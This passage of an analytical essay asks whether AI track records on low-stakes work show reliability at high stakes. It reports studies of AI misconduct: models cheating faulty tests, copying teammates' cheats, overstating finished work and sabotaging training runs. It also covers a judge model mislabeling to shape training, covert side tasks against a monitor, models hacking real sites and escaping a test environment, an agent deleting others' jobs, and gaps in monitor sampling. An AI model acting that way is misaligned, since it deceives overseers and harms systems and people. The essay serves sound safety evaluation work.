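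Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. This matters less when comparing one model's conduct across scenarios, although the size of each gap still depends on how the scenarios were written. Suspecting a test also didn't always go with better behaviour. Gemini covertly sabotaged the training run in 7 of the 12 trials where it mentioned it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

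### Working alone and working in a team

An AI agent's conduct can change even when the task stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

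Other agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

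Solo work and teamwork may not be the only classes that matter, because Vaid also found that a single sentence had a large effect on agents working alone. When the instructions mentioned that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 solo agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file did. A record of solo work under one set of instructions could therefore be a poor guide to solo work under another, and few evaluators would think to record the difference in instructions.

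The effect also depended on what the agent had just seen. Among agents that had worked on a problem where an accepted cheat was visible, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. For this kind of misconduct, what happened earlier in the conversation may matter more than the system's record over the past year.

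Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. But Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did, so a good result for one model in one setup may not extend to related models. Vaid's experiments also used only programming problems with a faulty test. Most used a single OpenAI model, and in most Vaid planted the first cheat.

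### Benchmarks, real work and work that is hard to check

Ability can also fail to carry over. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

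In November, Hong (2026) reported on the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The tasks were few, came from one organisation, and measured competence rather than honesty. But buyers of AI systems routinely use benchmarks to predict performance at real work, and here the benchmark results would have given them no reason to prefer either of the two leading models, despite a difference that would matter to most of them.

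Benchmarks and track records both favour work that is easy to grade. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, reports that models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program couldn't easily check. Its author expected much less of it in ordinary software work under close supervision.

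This is one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he says that his own use of AI is unusual. It isn't a controlled comparison, since his hard-to-check tasks were often harder in other ways too. But if he is right, failures are most common where reviewers are most likely to miss them. Suppose a system fails 1% of easily checked tasks and 20% of the others, and reviewers notice 90% of the failures in the first group but only 10% in the second. They will record failure rates of 0.9% and 2%, so the system will appear to fail about twice as often on the second group when it actually fails twenty times as often.

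The author also mentions that simply asking the model can catch some of these failures. When he asked one whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't. A clinic could ask its system the same question after every task and compare the answers with the clinic's records.

### Experiments that change the stakes

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of stakes. Several recent experiments come closer by keeping a task almost fixed and changing the stakes described in the text.

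Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble. The gamble first paid $5 or $15 with equal probability, an average of $10. They then raised the average in steps to $10 million, keeping the proportions the same, and found the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. A risk-neutral model would be indifferent at the gamble's average value, and a cautious one at a lower sum.

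When a gamble was worth $10 on average, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were willing to give up about 5% of that value for certainty. At $10 million, they were willing to give up about 15%, so they would take a sure $8.5 million over the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at all stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that someone who tries a model on a small investment before handing over a large one may be disappointed.

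GPT-5.6 Sol had given almost exactly the same answers when the researchers reworded a small gamble in dozens of ways, so its result shows that consistency under rewording doesn't guarantee consistency across stakes. The experiment shows that these models' choices respond to stated stakes. It doesn't show that the models become more or less reliable, because gambles have no correct answer and many clients would want more caution with larger sums. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) likewise reports that adding an internal signal associated with high stakes made a model's advice on minor decisions more cautious.

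Models may also respond to the numbers rather than to what anyone stands to lose. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same factor, which changed the units but affected nobody. Cooperation shifted by as much as 0.636, and the five models often moved in opposite directions. Much of the change happened at small payoffs, where a human player would hardly have noticed the difference in stakes.

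*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested twelve models on professional dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security, and took its correct answers from professional codes. Each dilemma had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, with the same rule applying to both. The models averaged 83.4% at low stakes and 93.7% at high stakes, so a low-stakes record would, on average, have understated how well they did when more was at stake.

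The ten-point average is misleading because higher stakes raised scores in some scenarios and lowered them in others. When a doctor had to tell a patient about an omission, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% if the consequences were serious and 8.8% if they were minor. When a doctor had to keep a patient's secret, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30% at high stakes, and ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models disclose more as the possible harm grows, which would raise scores where the rule requires disclosure and lower them where it forbids it. An evaluator who corrected every low-stakes score by the average would adjust the confidentiality scores in the wrong direction.

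All these dilemmas were written scenarios, and AI judges graded the answers. The judges didn't always agree. One of the largest gaps, 78 points for a type of national security secret, disappears if one particular judge's grades are used alone.

Stakes made little difference in another experiment. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend suppliers under a regulation that favoured certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. The models followed the regulation about as often for safety equipment, such as hard hats and fire extinguishers, as for toner and cleaning supplies. The difference was within 8 points in almost every comparison, and neither group of products had consistently higher compliance.

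This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each figure came from at most 25 trials, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The certificate also concerned environmental management, so hard hats from an uncertified supplier were not necessarily less safe, and breaking the rule for hard hats may have been no more serious than breaking it for toner. For some models, the company's own potential losses mattered much more. Gemini 3 Flash always followed a firmly worded rule when the prompt mentioned no fine, or a large fine and a likely audit, but followed it only 34% of the time when the prompt mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit. Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic stakes might have a different effect.

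A stated consequence also had a large effect in Lynch and colleagues' study of AI judges. The judges read transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what the prompt said about how developers would use the labels. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the correct one would help train future models not to refuse, 16.7% when the consequence was the reverse, and 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence. Judges from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend.

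Sorting these tasks by the size of the stakes would have hidden the effect, because the two stated consequences were about equally serious and differed only in direction. To detect it, an evaluator would have needed to know which outcomes the judge favoured.

### An experiment that varies only the stakes

None of these studies gives an agent the same practical work at several levels of stakes and counts how often it fails. Such an experiment would test directly whether a task's other features screen off stakes, by estimating

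P(F | S = high, X = x) − P(F | S = low, X = x)

for tasks whose other features *x* are the same. It could run like this:

1. Researchers collect tasks with checkable outcomes, such as deleting old records from a database without touching current ones.
2. They write several versions of each task that differ in one sentence about what a mistake would cost, from $20 to $2 million. Another version has an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case any extra sentence changes the agent's conduct.
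3. They run the agent on every version, each time in a fresh session and a random order.
4. Reviewers who can't see the stakes count the failures. The researchers plant known errors to check that reviewers catch the same share at every level.
5. The researchers separately vary what people could lose and what the agent might gain, since an agent could respond to one and ignore the other.

The agent would also need the same tools and the same time limit in every version. If it chose to use more of that time in the high-stakes versions, that would be part of the effect, and the researchers should record it without correcting for it.

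An experiment needs more tasks to detect a smaller effect. By a standard calculation, it needs roughly 100 tasks at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 10%, and about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. Repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't be enough, because the results might not apply to other tasks.

A bigger difficulty is that the $2 million would be fictional. If the failure rate stayed the same, that could be because stakes make no difference to the agent or because it treated the sentence as part of a test. If the failure rate changed, the experiment would show that the wording affects conduct, but real stakes might have a larger or smaller effect. Claude Opus 4's results in the blackmail scenario suggest that a model can behave very differently depending on whether a situation seems real or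 simulated.

Researchers can approximate real stakes without putting anyone at risk. A clinic could give its AI system the files of real patients who take blood thinners, while doctors make the actual decisions independently. The system would face the same questions and complications as it would in use. The clinic could then run copies of the files with a note saying that they come from a training exercise, and see whether the answers change. Presenting a serious task as an exercise is easier than making a minor task seem convincingly serious. But the system might still detect that its answers had no effect, and the patients' outcomes would show only whether the doctors' decisions had worked.

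## How AI developers' risk reports argue from past behaviour

AI developers rarely wait for an ideal experiment before they start using a new model, so they argue partly from how earlier models behaved. Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk that its Claude models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, without any human intending it, and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Such tampering would do the most damage where a model has the most access, but most of the record of past behaviour comes from ordinary work. The reports' conclusions therefore depend partly on which past cases Anthropic counts as evidence.

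### From testing to high-stakes use

The series began with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk very low but not negligible, partly because of its experience with earlier models, mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7. That part of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model hid bad behaviour during testing, or the tests missed an important kind of it, the model would probably behave in surprising ways after release, especially in high-stakes settings.
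2. Earlier models behaved much the same in internal testing, in use within the company, in ordinary outside use and in high-stakes outside use.
3. So the tests probably missed nothing major about those models.
4. Opus 4 is fairly similar to Sonnet 3.7, and most of its new uses are larger versions of uses that people had already tried.
5. So the tests of Opus 4 are probably a good guide to its conduct too.

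The reference class is all uses of recent Claude models. Premise 2, that conduct stayed the same when the stakes rose, makes the argument stronger than one from low-stakes work alone. But Anthropic bases this premise on its monitoring and on informal reports from users, and gives no count of high-stakes uses or of failures in them. Very few of the actions in its later study of agents appeared irreversible, so the high-stakes part of the record may be small.

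Anthropic also expects affected users to report many of the most consequential incidents, even where it doesn't monitor. That seems right for a deleted database but less convincing for a safety experiment whose results a model has slightly distorted, which is one of the harms the pilot report is about.

A problem discovered after release shows how tests can miss a context. The first results were largely encouraging because Opus 4 gently rebutted simulated users' delusions early in conversations. A larger investigation found that it became less reliable as conversations went on, and often ended up affirming beliefs it had questioned at first. Anthropic judged this irrelevant to sabotage, and it probably is, but it shows that the first tests hadn't covered enough long conversations.

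In a footnote, Anthropic allows one exception to premise 1. Its models might have had dangerous goals but "did not believe that they had yet been placed in situations" worth acting in. Such a model would be the patient agent that economists describe. Anthropic dismisses this possibility because it would require implausibly strong awareness and complex reasoning for models of that generation.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since people would then give it less access, but METR took more seriously the possibility that such a model would avoid notice until a better opportunity came. METR was also unsure how much weight Anthropic put on continuity with earlier models, compared with test results and informal observations.

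METR's main disagreement was about whether misaligned reasoning would show up in the model's written reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. It still considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models, so its conclusion also depended to some extent on their track record.

### Grouping a new model with its predecessors

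Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, puts experience with earlier models first among its reasons. Its argument is about whole models:

1. Earlier models, including Opus 4.5, have been in wide use, some of it relatively high-stakes.
2. If any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals, people would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody has seen any, although researchers inside and outside the company have looked.
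4. So Anthropic's way of developing models tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities.
6. So Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have such goals.

Step 4 changes what counts as a case. In a reliabilist's terms, the process is now Anthropic's method of developing models, and each token is a whole model. We may learn a lot about each model from millions of conversations, but the method has produced only a small number of models. Suppose it had produced ten, all free of dangerous goals. Even if we treat them as independent trials, the chance that the method produces a dangerous model could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, which gives a reason to expect this particular model to resemble the last one.

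Anthropic defends that premise in an appendix. It argues that if successive models have similar designs and similar scales of training, evidence about one is at least partial evidence about the next. It describes the differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as moderate, though the public version omits some of the details. Because Opus 4.5 was bad at scheming subtly when researchers tried to get it to, Anthropic concludes that a slightly more capable model probably couldn't scheme well enough to defeat every test. It also concludes that Opus 4.6's behaviour probably won't change much between testing and real use, because earlier models' behaviour didn't.

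The appendix also cites Opus 4.5's good conduct as a reason to trust it as an evaluator of Opus 4.6. Anthropic relies mainly on dozens of hours of human review for this, which is sensible because two models similar enough for one's record to count towards the other's may also share blind spots.

Anthropic lists in advance the differences that would stop its assessment from applying to a later model without further investigation. One is at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the previous model had. Another is a gain in reasoning ability equal to about three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Other conditions concern how models are used. For example, the assessment comes into doubt if a major government lets a Claude model heavily influence high-stakes decisions, or if models do nearly all the important work in a critical safety function and no expert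 reviews it closely.

This partly meets Conee and Feldman's demand for a principled rule, because Anthropic wrote down the limits of the class before seeing how the next model behaved. It also based some of those limits on stakes. The numerical limits are still matters of judgement, since nobody has shown that a model's goals stay the same under a fourfold increase in training but may change under a fivefold one.

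Anthropic concedes that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It also says that if a model decided it couldn't risk getting caught, and so did nothing wrong for many months after release, good conduct even in high-stakes work "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". Anthropic thinks current models are very unlikely to have reached that point without earlier models failing visibly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's first assessment of all its models together, came out the same month and gave the same rating, "very low but not negligible".

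METR agreed with that rating too, but doubted that the tests of Opus 4.6's conduct were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised them as tests, and METR pointed to some minor misaligned behaviours that the tests had missed and suspected there were others. METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Those weeks form a different reference class from the one in Anthropic's argument. They record the new model's own behaviour, so nobody has to show that it resembles its predecessor. But the record is short and presumably covers mostly ordinary tasks, and outsiders would hear only about incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

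### When the next model is much more capable

Two months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than usual between releases. This weakened the premise about similarity, so the company gave the continuity argument less weight. It maintained that the argument was still valid for the aspects of development that matter most for alignment, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

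That amounts to defining the class differently. Opus 4.6 belonged with Opus 4.5 because its training and capabilities were both similar, whereas Mythos Preview belongs with Opus 4.6 mainly because of how Anthropic trained it. If goals come from training, similar training is a reason to expect similar goals. But the argument also assumes that a model with bad goals would have revealed them, which depends on how well it can hide them. The record of less capable models is therefore weaker evidence about a much more capable successor. Anthropic accordingly relied more on direct tests of Mythos Preview, and noted that its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models had used much weaker models.

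Mythos Preview also had a smaller public record, because Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of outside customers. The kind of reassurance that METR took from weeks of public use was therefore mostly unavailable. This is likely to happen again, because a developer that thinks a model is unusually dangerous has good reason to restrict access to it.

### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

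Anthropic's second company-wide report, published in August 2026, covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal-only model called Model 2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. *Pervasive* misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it should appear in training or testing. *Context-dependent* misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

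Anthropic also separates forms of misalignment it has reason to think exist from unknown ones. For each kind, it breaks the risk down as

risk = (chance that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents).

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out how Anthropic rates these terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
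|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

The case for "very low" in the second row rests partly on earlier models. Anthropic argues that it trained them in similar ways, would have detected severe pervasive misalignment in them, and didn't find any. It makes the same argument in the third row, but with less confidence.

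It is right to have less confidence about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment. Ordinary use is a good reference class for pervasive misalignment almost by definition, since pervasive misalignment would show up there. For context-dependent misalignment, the relevant class is past uses in the dangerous context, but nobody knows what that context is, so an evaluator can't tell how many of the recorded uses belong to it.

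A very large record can still help if the dangerous context sometimes occurs. Suppose a company has records of ten million sessions, and the context comes up in one in 100,000, or 100 sessions in all. If the model misbehaves in half of those, a company that checks carefully will probably find some of the 50 cases. But if the context is having the power to approve one's own access to a system, and no model has had that power yet, then none of the ten million sessions belongs to the class, and collecting more sessions like them won't change that.

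### A context in which the model has much to gain

Mowshowitz objects that the context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or its having "the leverage to gain a lot" from misbehaving. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, and thinks it may be more dangerous. He accepts that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in these models, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is probably low. But he finds the distinction less reassuring than Anthropic does.

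In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic said its main worry about misconduct of this sort was that the situations that trigger it might also happen to offer a good opportunity for serious harm. It expected such coincidences to be rare. Suppose that 0.1% of situations offer an opportunity for serious sabotage, and that one model misbehaves in 1% of situations, for reasons unrelated to those opportunities. It will then misbehave when it has such an opportunity in one situation in 100,000. If a second model's misconduct is triggered by the opportunity itself, this happens in one situation in 1,000. The second model misbehaves only a tenth as often as the first, so its record looks better, but it commits serious sabotage a hundred times as often.

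Anthropic's best reply concerns its models' abilities. To betray people only when it has much to gain, a model has to recognise the right occasion, act competently when it comes, and hide its aims the rest of the time. The August report's central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In one test from the February report, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a side task secretly while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. In ordinary coding work, it also got dates wrong and deleted files by accident. If models improve gradually, some earlier model would have tried to hide its aims and done it badly, and people would probably have caught it.

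This is a good argument that a long, elaborate scheme would probably fail. At 18% per attempt, a model would succeed at five hidden tasks in a row only about once in 5,000 tries. But a model that waits for the best opportunity may need to succeed only once. Anthropic had conceded in the pilot report that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions.

The reply also applies better to a model that patiently pursues a hidden goal than to one that misbehaves out of habit. In February, Anthropic defined context-dependent misalignment as a model having a dangerous goal only in certain situations and doing nothing elsewhere to further or hide it. Such a model can behave well in every other situation without being good at concealment, because it has nothing to conceal there. Earlier models would not necessarily have slipped up in ordinary work either.

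Anthropic also replies in this case that a great many things would have to go right for one misaligned episode to cause a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this more of a heuristic than an argument. The reply is probably true of most of the pathways Anthropic considers, and it doesn't depend on the track record, so an unrepresentative record doesn't weaken it.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

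In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company thought its claims still implied a very low risk, but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

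According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the main cause was a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave several models internet access without the usual safeguards and ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

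Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people set such challenges. The tests are evidence against any broad claim that these models leave real people and organisations alone. Raising the rating while keeping the argument is consistent if the argument itself might be wrong. Mowshowitz, who has many criticisms of the report, says he would have chosen "low" for this reason even if he had accepted all its main claims.

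### Test runs that nobody checked until later

The continuity argument also requires that Anthropic would have noticed serious misconduct. A problem separate from the institute's tests casts doubt on this. In some of Anthropic's own evaluations, models were accidentally given internet access, and Mowshowitz counts three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic disclosed the problem on July 30.

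Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that the company began its investigation in July because OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of its test environment. It concluded that it also needed a process for verifying that an environment was sealed, and monitoring that would allow intervention during a test.

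The record of these evaluations contained no intrusions until the investigation found several. They had already happened, and the earlier record was clean only because nobody had looked closely enough. If the evaluations were meant to measure hacking ability, the models may have treated the intrusions as part of the task, which would make them weak evidence of hidden aims. They are much stronger evidence that Anthropic could fail to notice behaviour of this kind.

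Monitoring coverage varies a great deal between kinds of work. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's automated monitors checks all the output from its common agent tools when the model reasons at length. A monitor samples only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and the incidents behind the higher rating all occurred in that traffic, according to the blog. In the example of ten million sessions with 50 cases of misconduct, a monitor that sampled 10% of cases at random and detected all the misconduct in its sample would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing all 50. At 0.2%, that chance would be about 90%.

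The August report argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to make many attempts, that many of them would be visible to a monitor, and that Anthropic would catch at least one. This argument works for persistent misconduct on well-monitored work, but it is much weaker for a model that misbehaves a few times, on rare tasks, in traffic that hardly anyone checks.

Anthropic could reply that the gravest failures come to light anyway because of the damage they do, as happened in one case. Unmonitored agents were working on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted many other jobs. People noticed the agents because jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because nobody had recorded what the agent was doing. The damage showed that something had gone wrong but not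 whether the deletion was a mistake, which an evaluator needs to know before deciding what other tasks the failure bears on.

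## Whether the right class can be chosen without understanding the system

An evaluator who doesn't know why an agent deleted other people's jobs can't tell which other tasks the failure bears on. Much of reliabilism's appeal for AI was that nobody would need to know such things, since the theory asks only how often a process succeeds. Smart, James and colleagues, in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people in general implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning. But the need for insight may return when someone has to choose the class of cases:

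1. A broad class of past tasks and a narrow one can give different verdicts on whether a system is reliable enough.
2. Low-stakes outcomes can't show which verdict is right for a high-stakes task.
3. Only knowledge of whether the system responds to stakes can show that.
4. Such knowledge is a partial understanding of the system.
5. So nobody can tell that a system is reliable enough for a high-stakes task without partly understanding it.

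Premise 1 is true of the invented record if the user needs 99% reliability, but not if 80% is enough. The argument therefore applies mainly to uses that require high reliability, as high-stakes uses usually do.

Premise 2 is nearly right. Success on low-stakes tasks can't bring the expected failure rate at high stakes below a certain limit, unless a system that would fail at high stakes would also fail occasionally at low stakes. The evaluator would need a reason to expect those occasional failures, and the low-stakes record can't provide it.

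Premise 3 is false as it stands. The clinic could have doctors check the system's answers about blood thinners and so find out how well it does on them, without learning whether stakes affect it. The premise is plausible only where checked answers are missing or too few. Even there, knowing that stakes don't affect the system isn't enough to choose the right class, because questions about blood thinners may also be harder.

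Premise 4 depends on what counts as understanding. A nurse can know that a thermometer works the same way on babies and visitors without knowing how it works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to someone who doesn't know *all* of its epistemically relevant elements. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) adopts and refines this definition. On that definition, an evaluator could know how stakes affect a system even if the system as a whole is opaque to her. The argument therefore requires far less than full transparency, but more than a low-stakes record can provide.

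### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek devised computational reliabilism by applying Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
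- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge.

Of these, the history of implementations is most like a track record, but Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a checking method to have reasons to think it is reliable. For example, nobody should trust a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated if a faulty random-number generator set its starting positions. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Under their requirement, a clinic would need a reason to treat renewals as evidence about blood thinners.

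Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts its *reliability indicators* into three types. *Technical performance* includes error rates, testing and the handling of data. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the system uses sound concepts and expert knowledge from its field. The *social construction of reliability* is the process by which scientists and others debate a system's outputs, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them. Durán gives the example of a 2016 program that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals and did well only on the first type. It scored about 95% on a standard measure of accuracy, but he considers it unreliable because it had no connection to any research on crime.

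For Durán, reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases". Technical performance can't determine which range is appropriate, because every error rate is already measured over some class of cases. Expert knowledge is a better guide, since a pharmacist knows that stopping a blood thinner before surgery is a different problem from renewing blood-pressure tablets, whatever software the clinic uses.

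A case in Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) shows how experts can draw such a boundary. The system BenevolentAI searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers pointed out that the drug also suppresses part of the body's defence against viruses, which could harm patients with weak immune systems. Durán concludes that the system still appears reliable for everyone else. The critics used their knowledge of the drug to narrow the class and didn't need to understand the software.

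This is a good reply to the four-premise argument when the classes differ medically. It doesn't work for a stakes-responsive system, because medical knowledge, including pharmacology, can't reveal whether the system behaves differently when it detects danger.

Defining reliability relative to a task doesn't solve the problem either. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* defines reliability this way, and specifies a prediction task by its possible inputs, its possible outputs and the loss from each kind of error. If the loss includes real-world harm, taking a baby's temperature is a different task from taking a visitor's, although the thermometer does the same thing in both. If the loss leaves out that harm, decisions about renewals and about blood thinners may count as a single task, "medication decisions".

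### Rare errors and the Ariane 5 rocket

Humphreys objects that a single grave error can be reason enough to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán's 2025 paper replies to him, and one of its examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. The rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the number for its horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store.

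The Ariane 4 flights were a good record for the wrong class. An engineer could have seen this knowing almost nothing about the program except the largest number it could store, along with the velocity the new rocket would reach. A little understanding can therefore be enough to correct a choice of class. But a simulated flight along the new path could also have revealed the fault without anyone looking at the code.

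Durán proposes several conditions for deciding when to keep trusting a system. Under one of them, an indicator carries over to a new context only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. For instance, a face-recognition system's record on bare faces stops counting when people start wearing masks, and users should suspend judgement until the masks come off or the developers adapt the system. This is sensible advice for users who know the context has changed, but a clinic following it still has to answer its original question of whether blood thinners are a new context.

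*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three problems for the theory. The first is how warrant passes from the indicators to the outputs, and what makes an indicator grounds for calling a system reliable. The second is that a device's internal features may be essential to its reliability. The third is opacity about errors.

Durán doesn't answer these point by point, but his work suggests some replies. On warrant, he compares an AI system to a microscope, whose reliability comes from its optical design, the skill of its users and a community able to judge what those users report. He declines to say whether indicators have a special property that confers reliability. On internal features, he insists that his theory doesn't depend on revealing a system's mechanisms. Yet his technical indicators include the choice of architecture and the setting of parameters, so Alvarado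 seems to be right that a theory of reliability can't completely ignore the inside of the system.

Durán distinguishes errors caused by faults in the program, unsuitable methods and changes in the environment, and traces each to a kind of indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He also suggests running the system again, since a serious error that recurs under the same conditions is probably systematic. These methods are useful after a failure, but a clinic whose system has not yet failed on a blood thinner has no error to trace.

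### The comparison with drug trials

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they do. The philosopher Alex John London has suggested that people could come to rely on opaque AI systems in a similar way. Ratti and Zuchowski develop the suggestion in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, where they stress that a trial shows only that a molecule works at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, for certain patients and by a certain measure. A doctor then has to judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trial.

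They propose that developers keep an equivalent record for an AI system, covering the circumstances in which they built and tested it, its measured performance, and its intended use. If developers built a system to *inform* doctors' decisions, nobody should assume it can reliably *drive* them. By this standard, even a good track record of advice about blood thinners wouldn't justify the clinic in letting the system decide.

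A trial can also provide outcomes from the class that matters. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The first results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the staff. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results: radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The stakes were high, and the researchers could measure detection without explaining the system's reasoning.

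The comparison with drugs fails for a system that responds to its situation. A molecule can't detect that it is in a trial or that a patient's life depends on it. Patients and doctors can, so researchers often conceal from them who is getting the real drug. In a trial of an AI system that responds to stakes, researchers would also have to conceal the trial from the system.

Someone also has to decide which circumstances to record. Ratti and Zuchowski mention the users, the hardware and the source of the data, among other things. Pharmacologists know from long experience that age and kidney function often matter to a drug's effects. We have much less experience of what matters for an AI agent, and a sentence in its instructions may matter more than the hardware.

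### Robustness as well as accuracy

Vandenburgh requires more than a high success rate because he thinks users must *know* that an output is correct. He uses the *safety condition*, on which a person knows something only if the belief couldn't easily have been false. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief but would have been wrong a minute later. For an AI system, the condition concerns similar cases in which the system would give the same output. If the system identifies a gull against water, researchers can put a warbler against the same water and see whether the system still outputs "gull".

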